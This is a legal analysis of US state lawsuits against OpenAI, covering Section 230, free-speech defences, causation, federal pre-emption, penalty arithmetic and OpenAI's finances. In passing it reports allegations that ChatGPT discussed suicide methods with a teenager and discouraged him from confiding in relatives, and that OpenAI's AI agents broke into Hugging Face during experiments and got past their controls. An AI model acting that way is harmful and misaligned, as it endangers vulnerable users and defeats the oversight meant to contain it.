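Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, for example, the restaurant can sue the customer but generally not the review site. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so it can block an attorney general's claim as well as a private one.

OpenAI has to show that someone else wrote the content of ChatGPT's replies. Its best argument is that the model learned from text other people wrote and produces text only when a user asks for it. The argument is strongest when ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page. For example, if a teenager asks about a drug and ChatGPT copies a dangerous sentence from a forum, a forum user wrote that sentence.

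But most replies aren't copies. Under the statute, a company provides information if it is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing it, and OpenAI trained the model that generated the words. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the flat-sharing site Roommates.com had lost its protection for users' answers to questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, because the site required users to answer them. OpenAI contributes far more to a ChatGPT reply than Roommates.com did to its users' profiles.

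Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, agree with the states on this point. They said in 2023 that the law doesn't cover text generated by AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court suggested the same during a hearing that February. Judges don't have to follow either opinion.

Few courts have ruled on whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies. The Next Web (2026) overstated how much judges have settled when it reported in June that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. In the best-known chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company did not rely on Section 230. OpenAI raised it in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, but reports do not describe a decision on it.

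The states' case against Meta offers some guidance on how a court might treat the claims against OpenAI. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the states pursue their claims that Meta had misled the public about safety. She held that Section 230 blocked parts of their unfairness claims, including those about endless feeds, because these features present other people's posts. ChatGPT's conversations contain no posts from other users, so OpenAI would find it harder than Meta did to defend its design under Section 230.

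### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government, including state attorneys general and state judges, from punishing most speech or dictating what people say. A woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has told a federal court that OpenAI "can't hide behind the First Amendment", in the words of Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on her argument has been reported.

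#### OpenAI's own statements

The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and a court finds that claim misleading, the company can't defend it as free speech.

OpenAI's statements about research and corporate purpose are harder to classify as commercial speech because they look less like advertisements. OpenAI could argue that its pledge of computing power, or its account of how it tests agents, was part of a public debate about AI. Nike made a similar argument when a Californian sued it over press releases and letters in which it denied mistreating factory workers. In 2002 California's highest court held that those statements were commercial speech, because Nike had addressed them to potential customers and described its own business. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case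 without ruling on whether the statements were commercial speech. The California decision should help California more than the eight states, whose judges do not have to follow it.

#### ChatGPT's replies

Free speech is a much better defence when a state wants to change what ChatGPT says. An order to make ChatGPT less agreeable would change the content and tone of millions of conversations, including some with adults who want encouragement.

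Courts have often protected dangerous information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who nearly died after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. The court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product, partly because it feared that publishers would stop printing useful information. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. OpenAI can argue that a written answer about medicine or grief deserves at least as much protection as a violent game.

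The states can reply that no person chose ChatGPT's words, unlike those in the mushroom book. Judge Anne Conway considered this difference in *Garcia*. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, Conway refused the company's request to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech.

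Conway's decision was narrow. She said she was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech at that early stage, so Character Technologies could raise the argument again with more evidence. She also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. That right may be OpenAI's best defence, because it doesn't depend on whether a computer program can be a speaker. The subscribers who demanded the return of GPT-4o could be useful witnesses.

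Conway let Garcia's product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as poor age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A state court could divide the claims against OpenAI in a similar way. An order requiring age checks, parental alerts or limits on data collection would raise fewer free speech problems than one about ChatGPT's personality.

No appeals court had reviewed the ruling when Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary decision and doesn't bind any of the eight state courts, though it is the obvious case for the states' lawyers to cite.

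#### Encouraging suicide

Even if ChatGPT's replies count as speech, the First Amendment may not protect some of them. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend to go through with suicide, and held that the First Amendment did not protect her.

In 2014, Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. If other courts followed that ruling, a reply that explained a suicide method to a particular user would be easier to punish than one that merely sympathised with the user's wish to die.

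Both cases involved people who knew what they were doing. Courts do not recognise ChatGPT as having intent, so a state would need to show what OpenAI's staff knew about such replies.

#### The conflict with Section 230

OpenAI may have trouble using Section 230 and its own free speech rights as defences at the same time. To win under Section 230, it has to argue that ChatGPT's replies are someone else's information, which is hard to reconcile with claiming free speech protection for them as its own expression.

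In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against TikTok because of this conflict. The family of a 10-year-old girl had sued after she died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended to her. The Supreme Court had recently described a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression, so the appeals court held that TikTok could not treat its recommendations as entirely other people's content. Defendants are allowed to argue inconsistent defences, and OpenAI could also avoid the inconsistency by relying on its users' free-speech rights instead of its own.

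### Misuse and legal causation

A person who sues over an injury normally has to prove that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The defendant may escape liability if someone else's choice was the real cause.

#### Breach of the terms of use

In its answer to Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI said that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It pointed to its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It also said that users agree to use ChatGPT at their own risk.

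Under product law, manufacturers usually have to plan for misuse they can foresee. People stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even if it is labelled for sitting only. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee teenagers talking to ChatGPT about suicide, since it built software to detect those conversations.

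The terms should matter even less when a state sues, because a state such as Iowa never agreed to them. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could sue the Waffle House restaurant chain on behalf of an employee who had agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration, because the agency had made no such agreement. State courts are likely to apply the same reasoning to attorneys general enforcing state law.

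Warnings have helped OpenAI win at least one case. In May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the reply as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned that it could make mistakes. The journalist had also quickly learned that the story was untrue. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a teenager who believes what ChatGPT tells him about drugs.

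#### Suicide as an independent act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, so they did not consider anyone else's carelessness its legal cause. Many now make exceptions, for example when a hospital fails to protect a patient it knows to be suicidal. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT is not a hospital and has no power to restrain anyone. The families can reply that ChatGPT did more than fail to help, because it allegedly discussed methods and discouraged their children from confiding in relatives.

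The Raine chat logs show why a jury might have difficulty judging OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine made his own choice. If ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says, that supports the claim. If it also helped him plan his suicide, urging him to seek help doesn't cancel that out. The earlier Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google at least shows that jurors can blame a product's design for part of a young person's mental illness.

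#### Crimes by users

OpenAI has a stronger argument about shootings. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the Florida State University attack. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

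People usually have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, which favours OpenAI. In the best-known exception, a California court ruled in 1976 that therapists may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Some users treat ChatGPT as a therapist, but OpenAI did not agree to act as one.

The company can also cite the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of assisting the terrorist group behind the attack by letting its supporters use their services. The Court held that offering the same service to everyone was not enough to make the companies liable.

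Unlike Twitter, ChatGPT answers each user individually. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, OpenAI said in June that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police over two shootings. If those replies went to the gunmen, they suggest that ChatGPT had detected some sign of trouble, though not necessarily that it had recognised a plan to kill.

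The case would change if OpenAI's staff had reviewed an account before an attack, as they did before the killings in Tumbler Ridge. If they had read a threat and decided not to call the police, a jury could judge that decision.

#### What this means for the states

A state that fails to prove causation could still win on deception, but its claims of unfairness, negligence and defective design would probably fail. Zweifel-Keegan called the evidence that the states share, such as chat logs and whistleblower accounts, "limited". The states will need much more evidence to prove that ChatGPT caused harm across a whole population.

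The misuse defence barely applies to the claims about AI agents, because no customer was misusing the agents when they broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during its experiments. OpenAI can still dispute that it should have foreseen an attack on that scale.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law if Congress says so or if a company cannot obey both. It can also pre-empt a state rule that would obstruct Congress's aims. If OpenAI could show that federal law pre-empts the states' claims, it might end all eight cases with one argument.

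In Florida, OpenAI has made a version of this argument based on COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. Judge Aileen Cannon rejected it as a reason to keep the case in federal court, but she ruled only on which court should hear it. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides the state's claim.

That argument is not especially promising. COPPA bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent" with it. In a case about YouTube's tracking of children, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that a state law banning the same conduct as COPPA was consistent with it. Florida's count copies the federal standard, so that reasoning fits it well. Arkansas, Montana and Nebraska go further by protecting teenagers, whom COPPA doesn't cover. OpenAI could argue that these extra duties are inconsistent with COPPA, while the states could answer that Congress left the protection of teenagers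 to them.

#### The White House and Congress

No federal statute gives AI companies general protection from state consumer law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute unless Congress or the Constitution gives the president that power. The eight states are also suing mostly under laws that don't mention AI.

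In March 2026 the administration proposed that Congress override state laws regulating AI development but keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. It also proposed barring states from punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. A statute like this would probably spare the claims about misleading parents, but it could defeat the claims about mass shootings and the request to restrict self-improving models. Coverage of the suits up to early December mentions no new statute that would block them.

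#### Orders that reach beyond one state

OpenAI has a better constitutional argument against the most ambitious court orders. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts sometimes strike down state rules that interfere with it. Florida's proposed ban on new models without outside guardrails could raise this problem, because OpenAI does much of its model development in California for customers worldwide.

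The Supreme Court gave states considerable freedom to pass laws that affect businesses elsewhere when, in 2023, it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. Most of the farms were outside California, but the ban regulated only what could be sold inside the state. An Idaho judge who told engineers in San Francisco which models they could train would be going much further, because the order would control work done in another state. An order about how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT to people in Idaho would not have this problem.

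#### If Congress changes the law during the cases

Congress could end some of the October claims before a jury hears them by passing a law that protects AI developers. In 2005 it passed a similar law for gun manufacturers, which protected them from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their products and required courts to dismiss cases of that kind that were already pending.

Even the gun law allowed some claims about illegal marketing. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court let families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue the gunmaker Remington under the state's unfair trade practices law over how it advertised its rifle. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

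## Penalties, court orders and OpenAI's finances

The eight states want money from OpenAI and court orders that would change how it runs ChatGPT and tests new models. News reports don't give a total amount, and they describe some states' requests in much more detail than others'.

### What the states want

| Request | States that reports connect with it |
|---|---|
| Changes to how ChatGPT works | The eight as a group |
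| Civil penalties | The eight as a group, with amounts for Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska |
| Damages | The eight as a group |
| Refunds for customers | Iowa |
| Deletion of users' data | The eight as a group, with details for Iowa |
| Conditions on collecting sensitive data | Iowa |
| Limits on testing advanced models | The eight as a group, with details for Arkansas, Idaho and Iowa |
| Reports of agents that escape their controls | Idaho |

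The group entries come from Stanciuc and Zweifel-Keegan, who summarise the suits together, so a particular state may not have made every request listed. Other states may also have made some of the requests that reports mention only for Iowa or Idaho, because the complaints share so much text.

Iowa has the longest known list of demands. According to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026), the state wants OpenAI to reimburse customers and to delete all the data it obtained from Iowans before a ruling. OpenAI could keep collecting sensitive information only if it checked ages, explained how it used the data and got informed consent. Iowa also wants OpenAI to stop new tests of advanced models until outside experts have verified the safeguards.

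Idaho's request on testing is narrower. It would stop OpenAI from deploying or testing advanced models outside secure, independently verified environments, but tests inside them could continue. OpenAI would also have to report any incident in which an autonomous system got past its controls or used resources without permission.

Carolino reported that Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia want OpenAI to obey their consumer laws and stop its dangerous activities. A judge would have to turn these demands into specific instructions before anyone could enforce them.

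### The maximum penalty in each state

Each legislature has set a maximum penalty per violation, and a court can always impose less.

| State | Maximum under the general consumer statute | Conditions and increases | Maximum under another statute in the suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $10,000 | Wilful violations only | None |
| Arkansas | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 more if the victim is older or disabled | Not reported |
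| Idaho | $5,000 | None | None |
| Iowa | $40,000 | Up to $5,000 more if the victim is older | None |
| Kansas | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 more if the victim is older or disabled | None |
| Montana | $10,000 | Wilful violations only | $7,500 (privacy law) |
| Nebraska | $2,000 | None | $50,000 (design code) |
| West Virginia | $5,000 | Repeated and wilful violations only | None |

In Arizona, a violation can be "wilful" even if the company did not know its conduct was of the kind the law forbids, as long as it should have known. OpenAI's own publications about sycophancy and long conversations could help the state prove that OpenAI should have known.

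Nebraska's design code matters greatly to the case because violating it can carry a penalty 25 times as large as the one for ordinary deception. But the code has probably covered OpenAI only since July 2026.

The states that sued separately are seeking additional money. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages and disgorgement (the surrender of profits made through illegal conduct), according to PPC Land. Texas has the same basic maximum penalty. California's maximum is $2,500, but its Attorney General is also asking for abatement, an order to remove a public nuisance or pay to repair the damage. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the judge's abatement fund was larger than the jury's penalty.

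### What counts as one violation

The calculation itself is simple:

penalty = number of violations × amount per violation

Legislatures cap the penalty for each violation but often leave courts to decide how many violations occurred. A court could count a misleading web page as one violation because OpenAI published one statement, or it could count a violation for each day the page stayed up, each person who signed up or each conversation that followed.

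Kansas has clearer rules than most states for counting violations. If a violation involves an identifiable transaction with a customer, the state can count each transaction as a violation. If it is a continuing practice not tied to a particular transaction, each day is a separate violation.

Suppose OpenAI kept a misleading page for parents online for 500 days, and 100,000 Kansans bought subscriptions during that time. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

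| Counting rule | Violations | Total at Kansas's $10,000 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 10 | $100,000 |
| Each day | 500 | $5 million |
| Each paying subscriber | 100,000 | $1 billion |
| Each subscriber's conversation, at 200 per subscriber | 20 million | $200 billion |

Counting subscribers instead of days makes the penalty for the same conduct 200 times larger. Kansas would argue that every subscription was a transaction. OpenAI would answer that the page was general publicity, so violations should be counted by day. Few judges would seriously consider the figure in the last row.

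Iowa's $40,000 per violation appears to be the most severe of the general penalties, but the state's Consumer Fraud Act limits how violations are counted. Repeating a course of conduct to more than one person does not by itself make it several violations. If a court found 20 distinct deceptive practices, Iowa's ordinary maximum would be $800,000, compared with $4 billion if the state could count each of 100,000 customers as a violation.

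This limit makes Iowa's suit a much smaller financial threat than the headline figure suggests, unless the state can divide OpenAI's conduct into many separate practices. It may also partly explain Iowa's interest in refunds and court orders.

### How courts reduce large penalties

In 2012 an Arkansas judge ordered Johnson & Johnson and a subsidiary to pay about $1.2 billion in penalties of this kind over the marketing of Risperdal, an antipsychotic drug, but the state later lost the award. Nearly all of it came from a Medicaid fraud law, under which the judge imposed $5,000 for each of 238,874 prescriptions. Under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which Arkansas is now using against OpenAI, he imposed $2,500 for each of 4,569 letters to doctors, a total of $11.4 million.

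The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned both awards in 2014. It held that the Medicaid law did not cover the companies' conduct, and that jurors should not have seen a government letter criticising the marketing. OpenAI could hope for a similar result on appeal, since the states rely on novel theories and on evidence that OpenAI will probably challenge.

Judges also use their discretion to impose less than the maximum. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million in penalties for misleading people about surgical mesh. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 for each communication, half of what the law allowed. An appeals court cut the total to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said in conversations with doctors. A state that wanted to count ChatGPT conversations would have the same problem proving what was said unless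 it obtained the chats.

The US Constitution limits penalties by forbidding excessive fines. In 2019 the Supreme Court confirmed that this rule binds the states, in a case about a man who lost a $42,000 Land Rover over a small drug sale. Under a 1998 decision, a fine is excessive if it is "grossly disproportional" to the seriousness of the offence.

OpenAI might apply that test to the imaginary Kansans. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers would pay $24 million in a year, so a $1 billion penalty would be about 42 times what the company received from them. Kansas could reply that the harm includes injuries to teenagers as well as money wasted on subscriptions.

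But the constitutional limit on fines may not help OpenAI much if a court looks at each violation separately, because the court could then uphold a huge total as long as each fine was reasonable. Colorado's highest court took this approach in 2019, when a motel challenged $841,200 in daily fines for operating without insurance for injured workers. It ruled that companies are protected from excessive fines, but told the lower tribunals to compare each day's fine with that day's offence. The ruling doesn't bind courts in the eight states.

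### What OpenAI could afford

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cited in December. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Those figures imply spending of about $21 billion in the quarter.

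OpenAI does not publish its cash balance. In March 2026 it announced $122 billion in commitments from investors, at a valuation of $852 billion. If investors had paid all of the $122 billion in cash, it would cover nearly three years of losses at the third quarter's rate, but they do not necessarily hand over committed money at once. The valuation is an estimate of what the whole company is worth, and OpenAI could use that value to pay a judgment only by finding someone to buy shares or lend against them.

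New Mexico's verdict against Meta offers a rough way to estimate the eight states' claims. The $375 million penalty came to nearly $180 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents. The eight states have almost 24 million residents, so penalties at the same rate would total a little over $4 billion.

OpenAI lost that much about every five weeks in the third quarter. The estimate could easily be too high, because Iowa's counting rule is stricter and the average teenage user spends much less time on ChatGPT than social media users spend on their apps. It could be too low if the states also won abatement or proved many violations of Nebraska's design code.

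Nationwide penalties at New Mexico's rate would total about $60 billion, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue. Meta's settlement guaranteed the states about a fifth of that, spread over ten years. If OpenAI made the same payments, they would take about 2.4 per cent of its annualised revenue each year. That is four times the share they take of Meta's revenue, and OpenAI, unlike Meta, does not make a profit.

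### The planned share listing

The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that Florida's June lawsuit came weeks before OpenAI's planned initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. Reports up to early December 2026 do not mention a completed listing. OpenAI could have sent regulators a draft prospectus privately, as US rules allow, but would have to publish one at least 15 days before it began formally presenting the offer to investors.

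In a prospectus, a company must describe any lawsuit that matters to investors, including the court, the main parties, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. It must also mention cases it knows a government is planning to bring, which could include suits by members of the multistate investigation.

A company can usually leave out a claim for damages worth less than 10 per cent of its current assets (cash and other assets it expects to turn into cash within a year). But it has to add together cases that raise largely the same issues, so OpenAI could not count the eight October suits separately. The exception, which covers damages claims, is also a poor fit because the suits ask for penalties and court orders.

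Accounting rules require a company to record a loss as an expense immediately, even before a verdict, if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company must disclose the risk and either estimate the range or say that it cannot. OpenAI could plausibly say that it cannot estimate the range, because there are no rulings and no agreed way to count violations.

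A prospectus could also become evidence. Lawyers usually include blunt warnings about risks, because investors can sue over an omission. If OpenAI warned investors that ChatGPT might seriously harm vulnerable users while giving parents a more reassuring account, the states would point to the difference.

### Whether the lawsuits could bankrupt OpenAI

The day after the states sued, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a site run by Santa Clara University law professor Edward Lee, argued that bankruptcy was "now on the table". It cited about 80 injury and state suits, plus 29 over copyright, and said some analysts already expected OpenAI to run short of funding by 2027 without counting any liability from these cases. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had also said that AI companies would get "no liability shield" for safety risks.

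The site draws a comparison with Johnson & Johnson, which faced thousands of claims that its baby powder caused cancer. A unit the company created to hold those claims filed for bankruptcy in 2021.

That example does not support the argument very well. Johnson & Johnson itself never went bankrupt, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of its subsidiary's bankruptcy case because the subsidiary was not in financial distress, as Johnson & Johnson had promised to pay its bills. Two further attempts, one through a new subsidiary, also failed. OpenAI could not use bankruptcy just to deal with lawsuits while investors were still willing to fund it.

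The number of suits is also weak evidence, because the claims vary widely in size. The copyright cases may be the most dangerous. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies, so damages for 500,000 books could in theory reach $75 billion. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over roughly that many books. OpenAI could survive a settlement of that size, but probably not a $75 billion award.

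Texaco's case is a better precedent for the site's argument. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered the oil company to pay its rival Pennzoil $10.5 billion for interfering with a takeover. Texaco's assets were worth far more, but Texas law required it to post a bond for the full amount while it appealed. It could not get one, so it filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and then settled for $3 billion. Many states have since capped such bonds. The cap is $25 million in Arizona and Arkansas, so a huge verdict there should not force OpenAI into bankruptcy before it can appeal.

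The stronger version of the argument is that the penalties could weaken investors' confidence. A profitable company can pay a $4 billion penalty from its earnings, but OpenAI needs outside funding every month. If investors came to expect similar penalties from 50 states, they might demand worse terms or stop investing, and the company could fail long before it had to pay most of the claims. On present evidence, the October suits alone are unlikely to cause this, but they could make an existing shortage of money considerably worse.

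Bankruptcy would not necessarily free OpenAI from the states' claims. Government enforcement suits can generally continue during bankruptcy, as Kentucky's can against Character.AI, and federal law keeps a reorganised company liable for some debts to governments that arose from fraud.

#### Insurance

OpenAI probably cannot rely on insurance for much of the cost. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources gave a lower figure. Even $300 million is less than New Mexico's penalty against Meta. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims. A senior executive at Aon, the insurance broker that helped arrange the cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that build AI models.

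In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several other insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Many states also bar companies from insuring against penalties for deliberate wrongdoing, because the punishment would then fall on the insurer. OpenAI's major investors do not appear to have commented publicly on the eight suits.

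### When a court order costs more than a fine

Some of the orders would cost OpenAI very little. It already has parental alerts and age prediction, so an order to improve them would mainly require more staff and testing. Losing some teenage users would not reduce revenue much if most of them use the free version.

Iowa's demand for data deletion could cost OpenAI little or be ruinous, depending on what "data" includes. OpenAI can delete stored chats and account details fairly easily. If a court also required it to remove what a finished model had learned from Iowans' chats, OpenAI might have to retrain the model without those chats.

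The Federal Trade Commission has obtained orders like this against smaller companies. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. It also had to destroy any algorithms it had built with the data. For OpenAI, destroying algorithms would be far more expensive than the payment in such a deal. A judge would have to postpone some deletion, because families and other states may need the same chats as evidence.

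A ban on testing could cost OpenAI the most. The company takes in roughly $137 million a day at its November rate, and it depends on new models to keep customers from moving to Google or Anthropic. If an order delayed a model by three months and cost the company 5 per cent of its revenue during that time, the loss would be about $625 million. Idaho would need to prove 125,000 violations to impose a penalty of that size at its maximum of $5,000 per violation.

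Customers who left might not come back, and investors might value OpenAI less if a judge in one state could delay its next product. The company therefore has good reason to offer the states money and changes for teenagers if they drop the limits on testing.
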